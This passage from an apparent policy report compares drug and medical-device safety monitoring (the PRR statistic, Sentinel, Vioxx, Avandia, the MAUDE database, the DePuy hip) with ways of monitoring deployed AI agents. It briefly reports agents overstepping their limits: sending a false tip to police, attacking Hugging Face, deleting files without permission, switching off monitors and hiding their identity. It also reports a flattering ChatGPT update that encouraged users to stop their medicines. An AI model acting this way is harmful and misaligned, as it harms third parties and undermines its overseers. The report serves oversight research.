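Liver injury makes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, so its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. Evans and colleagues treated a combination of drug and reaction as a possible signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Regulators also use more elaborate versions of this method that are less easily skewed by a handful of reports.

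A PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely, because the calculation doesn't include how many people took it. The same 30 reports could produce a PRR of 10 at very different rates of injury. If 10,000 people took the drug and doctors reported every case, the rate would be 30 in 10,000. If a million people took it and doctors reported only 6% of cases, there would have been about 500 cases, or 5 in 10,000.

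The ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. If a news story about nausea brings in 2,000 extra reports about the drug, liver injury falls from 3% of its reports to 1%, and the PRR drops to 3.3. Another drug can hide the signal entirely, which pharmacologists call masking. If a notorious product instead adds 2,700 reports of liver injury to the comparison group, the PRR falls to about 1. EU regulators have studied whether the surge in reports during the Covid-19 pandemic caused masking.

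Most harm never reaches the databases. In a review in *Drug Safety*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) collected 37 studies that compared the number of reported reactions with the number found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. For studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. Regulators can't correct for this by multiplying the reports by a fixed number, because reporting varies between drugs and over time. The FDA gives publicity and the time a product has been on the market as two reasons for this variation, and it lists among the new system's limitations that reports can't establish how often an event occurs.

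Reports are therefore most useful for raising a suspicion, and most suspicions lead to no action. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two-thirds of which came from screening EudraVigilance. It closed roughly three-quarters of them and passed 33 to its safety committee, which assessed another 27 from national regulators. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new information for doctors and patients. One, about a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review after some elderly recipients needed hospital treatment.

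The EU also ran a pilot, which it has now ended, in which drug makers searched EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances. Between 2018 and 2025, makers submitted 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. This is weak evidence that makers search less thoroughly than regulators, because makers could also raise concerns in their periodic reports. But it doesn't suggest that regulators could leave the search to makers.

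### Sentinel: asking insurers a question

Databases of reported harms don't show how many people took a drug. Health insurers can supply that number because they pay for prescriptions and hospital visits, so their records also cover people who weren't harmed. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could use data on 100 million patients. In that system, called Sentinel, the records mostly stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them, known as data partners.

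Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new blood thinner causes more serious bleeding than an older one. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* and slides from HDRN (2024), a Canadian health-data network, a query runs roughly as follows:

1. Each data partner has already converted its records into a common format and removed or masked direct identifiers, so that the same program can run everywhere.
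2. The FDA's question becomes a program that defines who counts as a new user, which diagnosis codes count as serious bleeding and how long to follow each patient.
3. The partners retrieve the program, review it and run it on their own data.
4. They review the results and return them over a secure network.
5. Sentinel's operations centre combines the results and reports to the FDA.

One insurer might return 30 bleeds among 20,000 users of the new drug and 40 among 40,000 users of the old one. Another might return 24 among 12,000 and 45 among 30,000. The new drug's bleeding rate is 1.5 times the old one's at the first insurer and 1.33 times at the second. A real analysis would also adjust for differences between the patients, because doctors may give the new drug to people who are more likely to bleed anyway.

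The FDA usually receives only summaries, but the Sentinel Initiative allows it to receive individual patients' records, without direct identifiers, when a question requires them. Reviewers used such records for erenumab, a migraine drug, after a search produced an alert for a group of diseases of the brain's blood vessels. They looked at the patients' medical histories and thought the drug was unlikely to be the cause.

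By April 2024, Sentinel held 1.3 billion person-years of data and was still collecting data on 128.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). In one of the paper's examples, a published case described an infant who had dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA then used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had low blood sugar. It combined these findings with adverse-event reports, other published cases and poison-centre data, and approved new warnings for the whole class of drugs.

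Sentinel can also search for unsuspected harm by comparing a drug's users with other patients across thousands of diagnoses. So far this has been less productive. The assessment reports that the FDA investigated alerts from two such searches as possible new signals and closed both investigations at the first stage. Most of the other alerts were for side effects that trials had already found, such as nausea with semaglutide, or for conditions that patients had before they took the drug.

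Insurance claims also leave out a lot. A review by Maro and colleagues, cited in slides from the Sentinel System (2024), found that the FDA had judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021. A claim may show that a patient had a blood test but not the result, and it won't show aspirin bought at a supermarket. Cancers can take longer to develop than a patient stays with one insurer. Laboratory results and other structured clinical data were also the most common gap in a later count by the Sentinel Operations Center. To fill that gap, Sentinel has linked the claims of more than 20 million people to their electronic health records.

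The FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, whose results include 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. An analysis that finds no problem can be just as useful as one that leads to a change. After 17 studies between 2022 and 2024, the FDA concluded, partly from Sentinel's evidence, that it didn't need to act.

This arrangement may change. The FDA's minutes, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), describe plans for Sentinel 3.0, which would put all the data on one central platform for FDA staff to query directly. This would reduce the agency's reliance on outside experts, but the data partners would lose the chance to review each program before it ran on their patients' records. The current system is still running under a temporary contract that the FDA awarded to Harvard Pilgrim Health Care in March 2026.

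### Rofecoxib: records that the maker didn't control

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The following year a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those who took rofecoxib and 0.1% of those who took naproxen, an older drug. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective.

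Reports from doctors were little help. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to blame the painkiller. Someone had to compare large numbers of patients on different drugs to see a difference.

David Graham of the FDA and colleagues used records from Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan that also runs its own hospitals. Among everyone who had received a painkiller of this broad type between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. For each case, they picked four patients of the same age and sex, from the same region, who had not had such an event by the date of that case. They compared which drugs the two groups had been taking.

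The odds of a serious heart problem were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses of rofecoxib, the odds were about 3.6 times as high, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 10. Patients on naproxen had no lower risk than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which undermined Merck's explanation. Graham and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet* in 2005 and estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

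Graham presented the study's results in August 2004, but Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September because of another of its own trials, which compared the drug with a placebo. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Because the trial assigned patients at random, it was stronger evidence that rofecoxib caused the harm. But all its patients had a history of bowel polyps, whereas the Kaiser records covered people taking painkillers in ordinary life.

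A regulator without a routine way to query these records can lose a lot of time. The data that Graham and colleagues used ended in December 2001, almost three years before the withdrawal. Sentinel was partly a response to this case.

### Rosiglitazone: trial results that the maker had to disclose

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Outsiders could examine its risks because of a lawsuit over a different drug. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging it had concealed results about the use of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. To settle, GSK agreed to publish summaries of its clinical trials online.

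Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, used these summaries, FDA documents and published papers to analyse 42 trials of rosiglitazone. Many of the trials had never been published in a journal. In 2007 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

The finding rested on just 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among the others, so it depended heavily on the method. Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial and then combined the results. Adding up all the patients instead gives a heart attack rate of about 0.6% in both groups, but that comparison is misleading because one long trial with many heart attacks had twice as many patients on other drugs as on rosiglitazone.

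Their method left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. In *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Diamond, Bax and Kaul (2007) reanalysed the data with methods that could include those trials, and the estimated increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the trials had established neither a higher risk nor a lower one.

GSK also knew about the possible risk. In 2006 it had given the FDA its own pooled analysis, which found about 30% more events caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The FDA already had much of the evidence when Nissen and Wolski published. Their paper showed the evidence to doctors and patients, and other researchers could check it because the trial summaries were public.

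Later studies didn't settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. In RECORD, a GSK trial of 4,447 patients published in 2009, heart attacks were 14% more common with rosiglitazone, but the confidence interval ran from 20% fewer to 63% more. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer who examined the case files argued that some had been mishandled. In 2010 Graham and colleagues compared rosiglitazone with a similar drug, pioglitazone, in the records of 227,571 older Americans. They found more strokes, heart failure and deaths with rosiglitazone but no clear difference in heart attacks.

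That September the FDA severely restricted the drug, and the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending it. The FDA also required GSK to arrange an independent review of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University went through the cases again and reached much the same result as the original trial, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions.

In 2020 Wallach and colleagues re-examined the question in the *BMJ* using data on individual patients, which GSK had since made available to researchers. They compared the patient data from 29 trials with the summaries that earlier analyses had used, and in 26 of the trials they found more heart attacks than the summaries had shown. Across the 33 trials for which they had individual data, heart failure was clearly more common with rosiglitazone. They estimated 17% more heart attacks, with a confidence interval from 8% fewer to 51% more.

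## How does the FDA watch medical devices in use?

The FDA also regulates medical devices, which range from artificial hips and insulin pumps to software that reads brain scans. Many reach patients with less evidence than a new drug needs. Under a procedure called 510(k), a maker may sell a device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. High-risk devices get a stricter review, but it doesn't catch every problem. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* describes research in *JAMA* on high-risk therapeutic devices from the last decade. More than a third had serious recalls, and the recalled devices had no consistent characteristics that could have warned reviewers.

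### What makers and hospitals have to report

The reporting rules are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises the main deadlines:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | Events that call for urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
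| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and maker | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |

The hospital rules also cover nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. Suppose an infusion pump delivers a drug too fast and a nurse stops it before the patient is harmed. The hospital doesn't have to report this to anyone, because its duty doesn't cover malfunctions. If the nurse complains to the maker, the maker has to decide whether the same fault could seriously injure another patient. If so, it has 30 days to report the fault. Under FDA's *21 CFR Part 803*, the 30 days start when any employee of the maker learns of a reportable event, so a company can't extend the deadline by leaving a complaint with its sales staff.

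In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report too, which gives the FDA information about deaths that doesn't depend on the maker. If a hospital reports a death and the maker doesn't, the FDA has a reason to ask why. This check is weaker for injuries, because the hospital usually reports those only to the maker and sends the FDA a yearly summary.

The FDA has published the reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Each entry describes the event and may show when the maker learned of it, when the FDA received the report and whether the maker examined the device. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details before publication.

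MAUDE can show that several hospitals have had the same problem with a pump, which may be enough to start an investigation. It can't show how often the problem occurs, for much the same reasons that the drug databases can't. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) wrote in May that the FDA expected to replace MAUDE by the end of that month with AEMS, which already holds its drug reports, but a new database won't remove these limits.

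### Ordering a study and inspecting the maker

The FDA can order a device's maker to study a question that arises from reports but can't be answered with them. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives it this power over certain moderate- and high-risk devices, at approval or any time afterwards. Eligible devices include those whose failure would probably have serious consequences and those that stay in the body for more than a year. For example, the FDA could require a pump's maker to follow 2,000 patients for three years and record every overdose. Unlike MAUDE, the study would have a known number of patients, so it could measure the overdose rate.

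The maker runs the study, but the FDA must approve the plan, which keeps the company from choosing an easy question. The process is slow. According to MedDeviceGuide, a maker has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists only 22 active orders. A maker can stop selling the device instead of studying it. In 2012 the FDA sent orders to 34 makers of surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, and most of them took their products off the market. The withdrawals protected future patients but left less evidence for women who already had the mesh.

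The FDA can also send inspectors to the maker, who may read and copy the files behind its reports, including its reasons for deciding that an event was not reportable. Makers must keep a file of complaints, and the FDA defines "complaint" broadly enough to include a phone remark about a device's reliability. If an inspector randomly samples 200 of a company's 20,000 complaints and finds six that it should have reported but didn't, the company has probably failed to report about 600. No search of MAUDE could produce that estimate. But the inspector can sample only the complaints that the company recorded.

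For prescription devices, inspectors are allowed to see shipment records, which show how many devices the maker sent out but not how many patients used them. The law bars inspectors from seeing most financial, pricing and research data. Makers could also withhold their internal audit reports until February 2026, when a new quality regulation ended that exemption.

### Why devices are harder to follow than drugs

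A pump may get a new battery one year and new software the next, whereas a tablet usually keeps the same active ingredient. For many such changes to a device, the maker only has to record why it thinks the device doesn't need a new clearance. Reports on the pump can therefore mix several versions. If one version makes up a tenth of the pumps and fails 5% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. An analyst who can't separate the versions could miss that one fails ten times as often as the rest.

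How well a device works also depends on the person using it. When a surgical stapler fails to seal a blood vessel, the stapler may be faulty, the surgeon may have chosen the wrong staples, or the tissue may have been too thick. The maker can blame the surgeon, and a single report is rarely enough to establish the cause, especially if the hospital has thrown the stapler away.

Health records often don't show which device a patient received. A pharmacy's insurance claim contains a code for the exact drug and strength. Since 2013 the FDA has been phasing in a similar code for device labels, but standard insurance claims have no field for it. A claim can show that a surgeon replaced a hip, but not which of dozens of models the surgeon used. This makes it hard for Sentinel to compare devices the way it compares drugs.

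### Reports the public couldn't see

From 1997 to June 2019, the FDA let some makers send quarterly summaries of certain events instead of individual reports. It called this alternative summary reporting and meant it for problems it already understood well. The summaries didn't appear in MAUDE. MedTech Dive reported that the agency granted 108 such exemptions. The files it eventually released contained more than 600,000 summary reports with over six million records, according to RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data*.

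For surgical staplers, KFF Health News found 84 reports of harm in the public database, MAUDE, and nearly 10,000 in the hidden one, so a surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The hidden database also held nearly half a million reports on breast implants. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reports that the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018.

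The FDA had the summaries all along, so its own staff could have counted the stapler failures. But the summaries were hidden from outsiders who might have noticed a problem that the FDA had missed or judged acceptable. These outsiders included the staff of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies device safety, who search the public data daily for signs of trouble. When reporters requested the hidden files under freedom of information law, the FDA said it would need up to 22 months. It ended the programme after the reporters published their stories.

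But summary reporting continued in other forms. Since 2018, eligible makers have been able to report certain malfunctions every quarter under a public, voluntary programme. The FDA granted further exemptions without publishing them, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026), which describes a new study in the *BMJ*. In that study, 38% of the summary reports gave "insufficient information" as the device problem, and 11% listed one event when they covered several, so a count would miss nearly 12,000 events. Outside researchers could find these errors because the reports were public.

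### Reports that came late

In 2025 Everhart and colleagues measured how often makers met the 30-day deadline. They took 4,432,548 reports that the FDA had received from makers between September 2019 and December 2022, and compared the date on which each maker said it had learned of the event with the date on which the report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

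| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group announced that makers missed the deadline for over 1.2 million reports. That figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. The makers' own dates show that about 600,000 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. The true number could be higher, because a maker that reports late can also misstate when it learned of the event.

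The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. But three makers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. This suggests that most companies can meet the deadline and that the FDA could prevent many late reports by acting against a few companies. The researchers recommended warning letters and further enforcement.

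Even if other manufacturers report on time, the FDA can miss problems with a device whose maker doesn't. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the sound-reducing foam inside them was breaking down. MedTech Dive cites an investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica, which found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. During that time, the machines would have looked safer in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, than in the company's own files.

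### The hip that two registries caught

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal-on-metal artificial hip called the ASR (articular surface replacement). The FDA cleared one version in 2005 through the 510(k) procedure, without a clinical trial. As the metal parts rubbed together, they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and some patients needed a second operation, called a revision, to replace the implant.

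Surgeons, not manufacturers, run Australia's national joint replacement registry. For almost every joint replacement in the country, the hospital records the patient, the date and the catalogue number of each part. If a surgeon later replaces the implant, the registry links the second operation to the first. These linked records show how many patients received each model and how many later had it replaced.

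An individual surgeon can't easily see such a difference. Suppose an ordinary hip has a 4% chance of revision within five years and a faulty one has a 12% chance. A surgeon who implants 20 of the faulty hips should expect two or three revisions. But 20 ordinary hips would have about a 19% chance of needing two or more, so the surgeon could reasonably blame bad luck. In a registry with 1,000 patients who have the faulty hip, the expected number of revisions would be 120 instead of 40, a gap far too large to be chance.

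In 2007, the Australian registry identified the ASR as having an unusually high revision rate. DePuy withdrew it from Australia in December 2009 but kept selling it elsewhere. In August 2010, DePuy recalled it worldwide, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. The company cited new data from the National Joint Registry of England and Wales showing that about 12% of patients with one version and 13% with the other had needed a revision within five years.

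DePuy had argued that poor surgical technique was causing the failures. The registry data made this harder to defend, because it came from many surgeons who got better results with other hips. Technique may still have mattered, since a badly angled cup wears faster. But if ordinary surgical errors make one hip fail more often than others, its design is part of the problem.

The registries couldn't force DePuy to act, and almost three years passed between the first Australian warning and the worldwide recall. The United States had no comparable national registry, so the FDA couldn't have made the same comparison with American patients. In May 2011, nine months after DePuy recalled the ASR, the FDA ordered 21 makers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out section 522 studies. DePuy also had information that the registries lacked. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that an internal analysis from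 2011 had estimated that almost 40% of the hips would fail within five years.

### Devices that contain AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. Most of them analyse medical images. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about medical software from 2015 to 2019, among 5.1 million for all devices. That count covers stand-alone software, with or without AI, and leaves out programs built into other equipment. The low count could mean that the software was safe, that few people used it, or that users didn't recognise its failures.

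In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues examined the MAUDE reports for about 950 AI-enabled devices. They found that reports often lacked basic information and that the database's categories were a poor fit for the ways AI fails. An AI model can fail without anything breaking. A hospital's patients or scanners may come to differ from those in the training data (covariate shift). The relationship between the data and the right answer may also change (concept drift), for example because a new treatment alters which patients are at risk. A model can also give different answers to nearly identical cases.

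Software might detect 95% of strokes when a hospital installs it, but only 85% after the hospital buys a new scanner. If the hospital sees 200 strokes a year, the software would then miss 30 instead of 10. A radiologist would catch some of the misses, and the rest would look like ordinary diagnostic errors, so nobody would file a report. To see the decline, someone would have to compare the software's answers with the final diagnoses of all 200 patients. Even if people did file reports, an analyst might not be able to tell whether a software update had caused the problem, because MAUDE's public fields include a model number and a lot number but no separate field for the software version.

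AI software also changes more often than most devices. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to describe the changes, set out how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the stroke software, the plan might let the maker retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as it still detects 95% of strokes in a set of test images not used in training. If an update passes, the maker can release it without a new application, but adding tumour detection would require one.

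The plan lets the FDA set the test before the maker knows the result, and inspectors can later check whether the maker followed the plan. But passing the test shows only how the update performs on the test set. Unless the plan also requires monitoring in hospitals, the FDA may not learn if the software performs worse there.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted to know which measures and data sources hospitals and companies rely on, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The request set no new requirements. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) followed it with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which also covers monitoring after release. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It drew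 more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach to risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products.

The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced a contract from the agency to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Yesil reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards. ECRI has separately opened its own problem-reporting network to AI errors and has started to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

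The hospital data could reveal a decline like the one in the stroke example, if the hospitals record the final diagnoses and the software version along with the software's answers. The data could also show whether doctors catch the software's mistakes. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, doubts that requiring a doctor to look at each image is enough, since a quick glance doesn't show how often the doctor would notice a serious error. Hospitals that join may have better staff and equipment than others, so good results there wouldn't prove that the software works well everywhere.

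## Which of the medical arrangements would work for AI agents?

Most of the medical arrangements could work for agents that customers use. Fewer would work for agents that a developer uses internally, because the developer usually holds the only full log.

| Medical arrangement | Counterpart for AI agents | Access it needs | Claim it could help to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Developers and business customers report serious events by a deadline | Deployment records of each event | The agent has not done X (one report can refute this, but silence can't confirm it) |
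| Count of total use | Number of sessions, by model version and permissions | Totals from deployment records | The agent does X at most at a given rate |
| Queries to data that stays with its holder | Customers, cloud providers or the developer run an evaluator's search program and return counts | Indirect access to deployment records | The agent has not done X, or does it at most at a given rate |
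| Independent registry | A body outside the developer records agents' work and what later went wrong with it | Customers' deployment records | The agent does X at most at a given rate, including harm that appears late |
| Inspection | Inspectors at the developer choose and read raw logs, alerts and incident files | Deployment records and company information | The company's monitors would notice X; the agent in use is the one that was tested |
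| Named responsible person | One employee answers for the logs and the reports | Company information | None directly |
| Compelled study | A regulator sets the question and approves the test plan | Black-box to white-box access, depending on the question | The agent can do X, or cannot |

### What a company would have to report

A drug's maker can report a death without deciding whether the drug caused it, because everyone agrees that a death counts. There is no such agreement on what counts as an incident for AI agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing definitions. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses. It is also unclear how to count repeats. Suppose an update makes the coding agent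 delete a configuration file in 4,000 repositories. One report is enough to warn a regulator, but an evaluator who wants to calculate an incident rate needs to know about all 4,000.

The reporting rule for device malfunctions, which applies even when nobody is hurt, suits agents better than a rule based on harm. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police injured no one, so a duty to report only deaths and injuries would not have covered it. A regulator could list the agent actions that a developer must report, such as sending data to a forbidden address, switching off a monitor or giving false information to a public authority. The list would also need an open category for unforeseen actions.

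*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends that mandatory reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and that voluntary reports cover the rest. It warns that a broad or vague duty could discourage reporting or flood the system with poor data. Listing the specific acts that must be reported would make the duty less vague. For frequent minor acts, developers could publish counts instead of thousands of separate reports.

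Developers' monitors won't find every event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Collecting reports from several groups can help. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, which receives reports through more than ten systems. For drug reactions, the median reporting rate in Hazell and Shakir's review was 6%. Part of the difference is that a collision is much easier to notice than a side effect.

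### Counting sessions

A count of total use would probably be the easiest arrangement to copy. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that the major commercial providers already meter every request, partly for billing. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggested in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments start by asking for this total and for breakdowns by industry and by how much the AI uses tools. They acknowledge that the total is coarse and that companies may consider the breakdowns commercially sensitive.

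The regulator would have to choose the unit for reporting incident rates. Suppose the coding agent deleted customers' files without permission 50 times last month, in 10 million sessions of 200 requests each. That is one deletion per 200,000 sessions, or one per 40 million requests. If the agent was technically able to delete files in only a million of those sessions, the rate among them is one in 20,000. All three rates are correct, and a developer that could choose between them would have a reason to publish the lowest.

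### Who else holds the records

Sentinel's data partners are insurers and health systems, not drug makers. But when an evaluator sends a search program to an AI developer's servers, the developer being examined decides which logs the program can reach. The result may be right, but an outsider needs a second set of records to check it. When customers use the agent, two groups besides the developer may have such records.

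| Holder | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, tool calls, raw reasoning and model version, if the agent runs on its service | What happened afterwards on the customer's systems |
| Business customer | Permissions, network logs, changed files and the resulting damage | Raw reasoning, silent model updates and other customers' incidents |
| Cloud provider that hosts the model | Requests, answers, accounts and total use | Effects on the customer's systems, and use of the model elsewhere |

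Business customers most resemble Sentinel's insurers. A single customer would rarely see enough sessions to detect an uncommon failure. If the agent leaks data in one session in 100,000, a company that runs 20,000 sessions a month has an 18% chance of seeing at least one leak that month. Five hundred such companies would together have about 100 leaks a month.

Two sets of records can also show how much both holders have missed. Suppose the developer finds 30 leaks in these companies' sessions, the companies find 20 in their own network logs, and 12 leaks appear on both lists. The developer found 12 of the companies' 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all leaks, its 30 imply a total of

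30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

Together the lists contain 38 different leaks, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to catch the same obvious leaks, the true total is higher than the estimate.

But customers also have reasons to stay silent. A bank may not want to admit that its agent leaked data, especially if the bank had given it too many permissions. A neutral body that returned only combined counts would make it easier for the bank to take part. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for medical AI, in which developers track the software's stability and the organisations that adopt it track safety in use. It warns that separate stores of data may prevent monitoring across organisations.

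Cloud providers are best placed to supply the count of total use. Ansari notes that a cloud platform can see every request it routes, whichever company made the model. It could also record which model file its servers load, which would help to check that the agent in use is the one that was tested. But Stein and colleagues point out that customers often expect privacy from the host, and a provider that only rents out servers may see little more than how much computing power the developer uses. Cloud providers also aren't always neutral. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose models it offers on its cloud. Finally, cloud providers can't see any use of freely downloadable models that customers run on their own machines.

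Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer normally stored nothing. US drug makers must keep safety records for ten years. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents would be more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

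An agent used inside the developer has no business customer, so the only records besides the developer's may belong to the people the agent harms. Those people may not know that an agent was involved, as the Philadelphia police did not. Stein and colleagues recommend that agents carry identifiers showing which developer is accountable, which would help outsiders know whom to ask. Identifiers wouldn't help with an agent that hides its identity or does its damage entirely inside the company.

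### A registry for harm that appears late

The Australian hip registry could compare implants because it recorded nearly every operation and linked it to any later repair. Public AI incident databases don't do this. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, and lack the logs needed to find causes. Wei and Heim add that the databases have little support from industry and government. Like reports of drug reactions, they can point to a possible problem but can't be used to calculate how often it occurs.

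A closer counterpart would record which changes to a company's software an agent wrote, which version of the agent wrote them, and which later needed a security fix. If 3% of one version's changes needed a fix within six months, compared with 1% for other versions on similar work, customers would have good reason to avoid that version. The developer's logs couldn't show this, because the agent's session would have ended months before anyone found the flaw. Customers could run such a registry without access to the model, as long as they knew which version they were using.

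### Inspection, responsibility and ordered studies

Inspection is the most useful of these arrangements for agents that a developer uses internally. Like the FDA inspector who samples a manufacturer's complaints, an inspector could choose dates on arrival, draw sessions from the server records and check whether the company had reported the harmful ones. However, an evaluator who works at a company by invitation lacks the FDA inspector's legal right to enter.

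A file like the one EU drug makers keep on their safety systems would be more useful than a named responsible person, because an AI developer could list in it where each log is kept, what it omits and when the company deletes it. METR had to go back to OpenAI for a more complete set of transcripts, and such a file might have shown METR the gaps the first time. Both the person and the file would make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody knew, though neither is evidence of how the agent behaved.

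*Testing the Black Box* (2026) calls the FDA's power to order studies of devices an "imperfect but instructive analogy" for chatbots that give health advice. The FDA's usual timetable wouldn't suit AI agents, because it gives a device's maker 15 months to start a study, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. But testing software takes much less time than following patients. A regulator could require 30,000 test runs within a week, or have an evaluator retrain a copy of the model to look for a hidden ability. Ordered studies are most valuable for checking claims that an agent cannot do something, since ordinary use may never test that ability.

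### Harm within hours, new versions within weeks

The drug makers' 15-day reporting deadline would be too slow for agents. If an agent runs a million times a day and does harm once in 100,000 runs, it will do harm about another 150 times before the report is due. In July, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face less than three days after they first exchanged messages. A rule for agents would therefore need to require a short alert within hours and a full report later.

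Software is also quicker to withdraw than an implant such as an artificial hip, which takes another operation to replace if it is recalled. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage some to stop taking their medicines. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. But a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

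Frequent updates make it harder to know which version caused the harm. *Testing the Black Box* asks developers to give each version a stable identifier and to publish meaningful changes. A name alone may not be enough, because the developer might change the model without changing its name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable record that links an agent's behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when an assumption they depend on no longer holds. For example, a finding about the coding agent could expire when the developer gives it permission to send email.

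### A product that may notice the regulator

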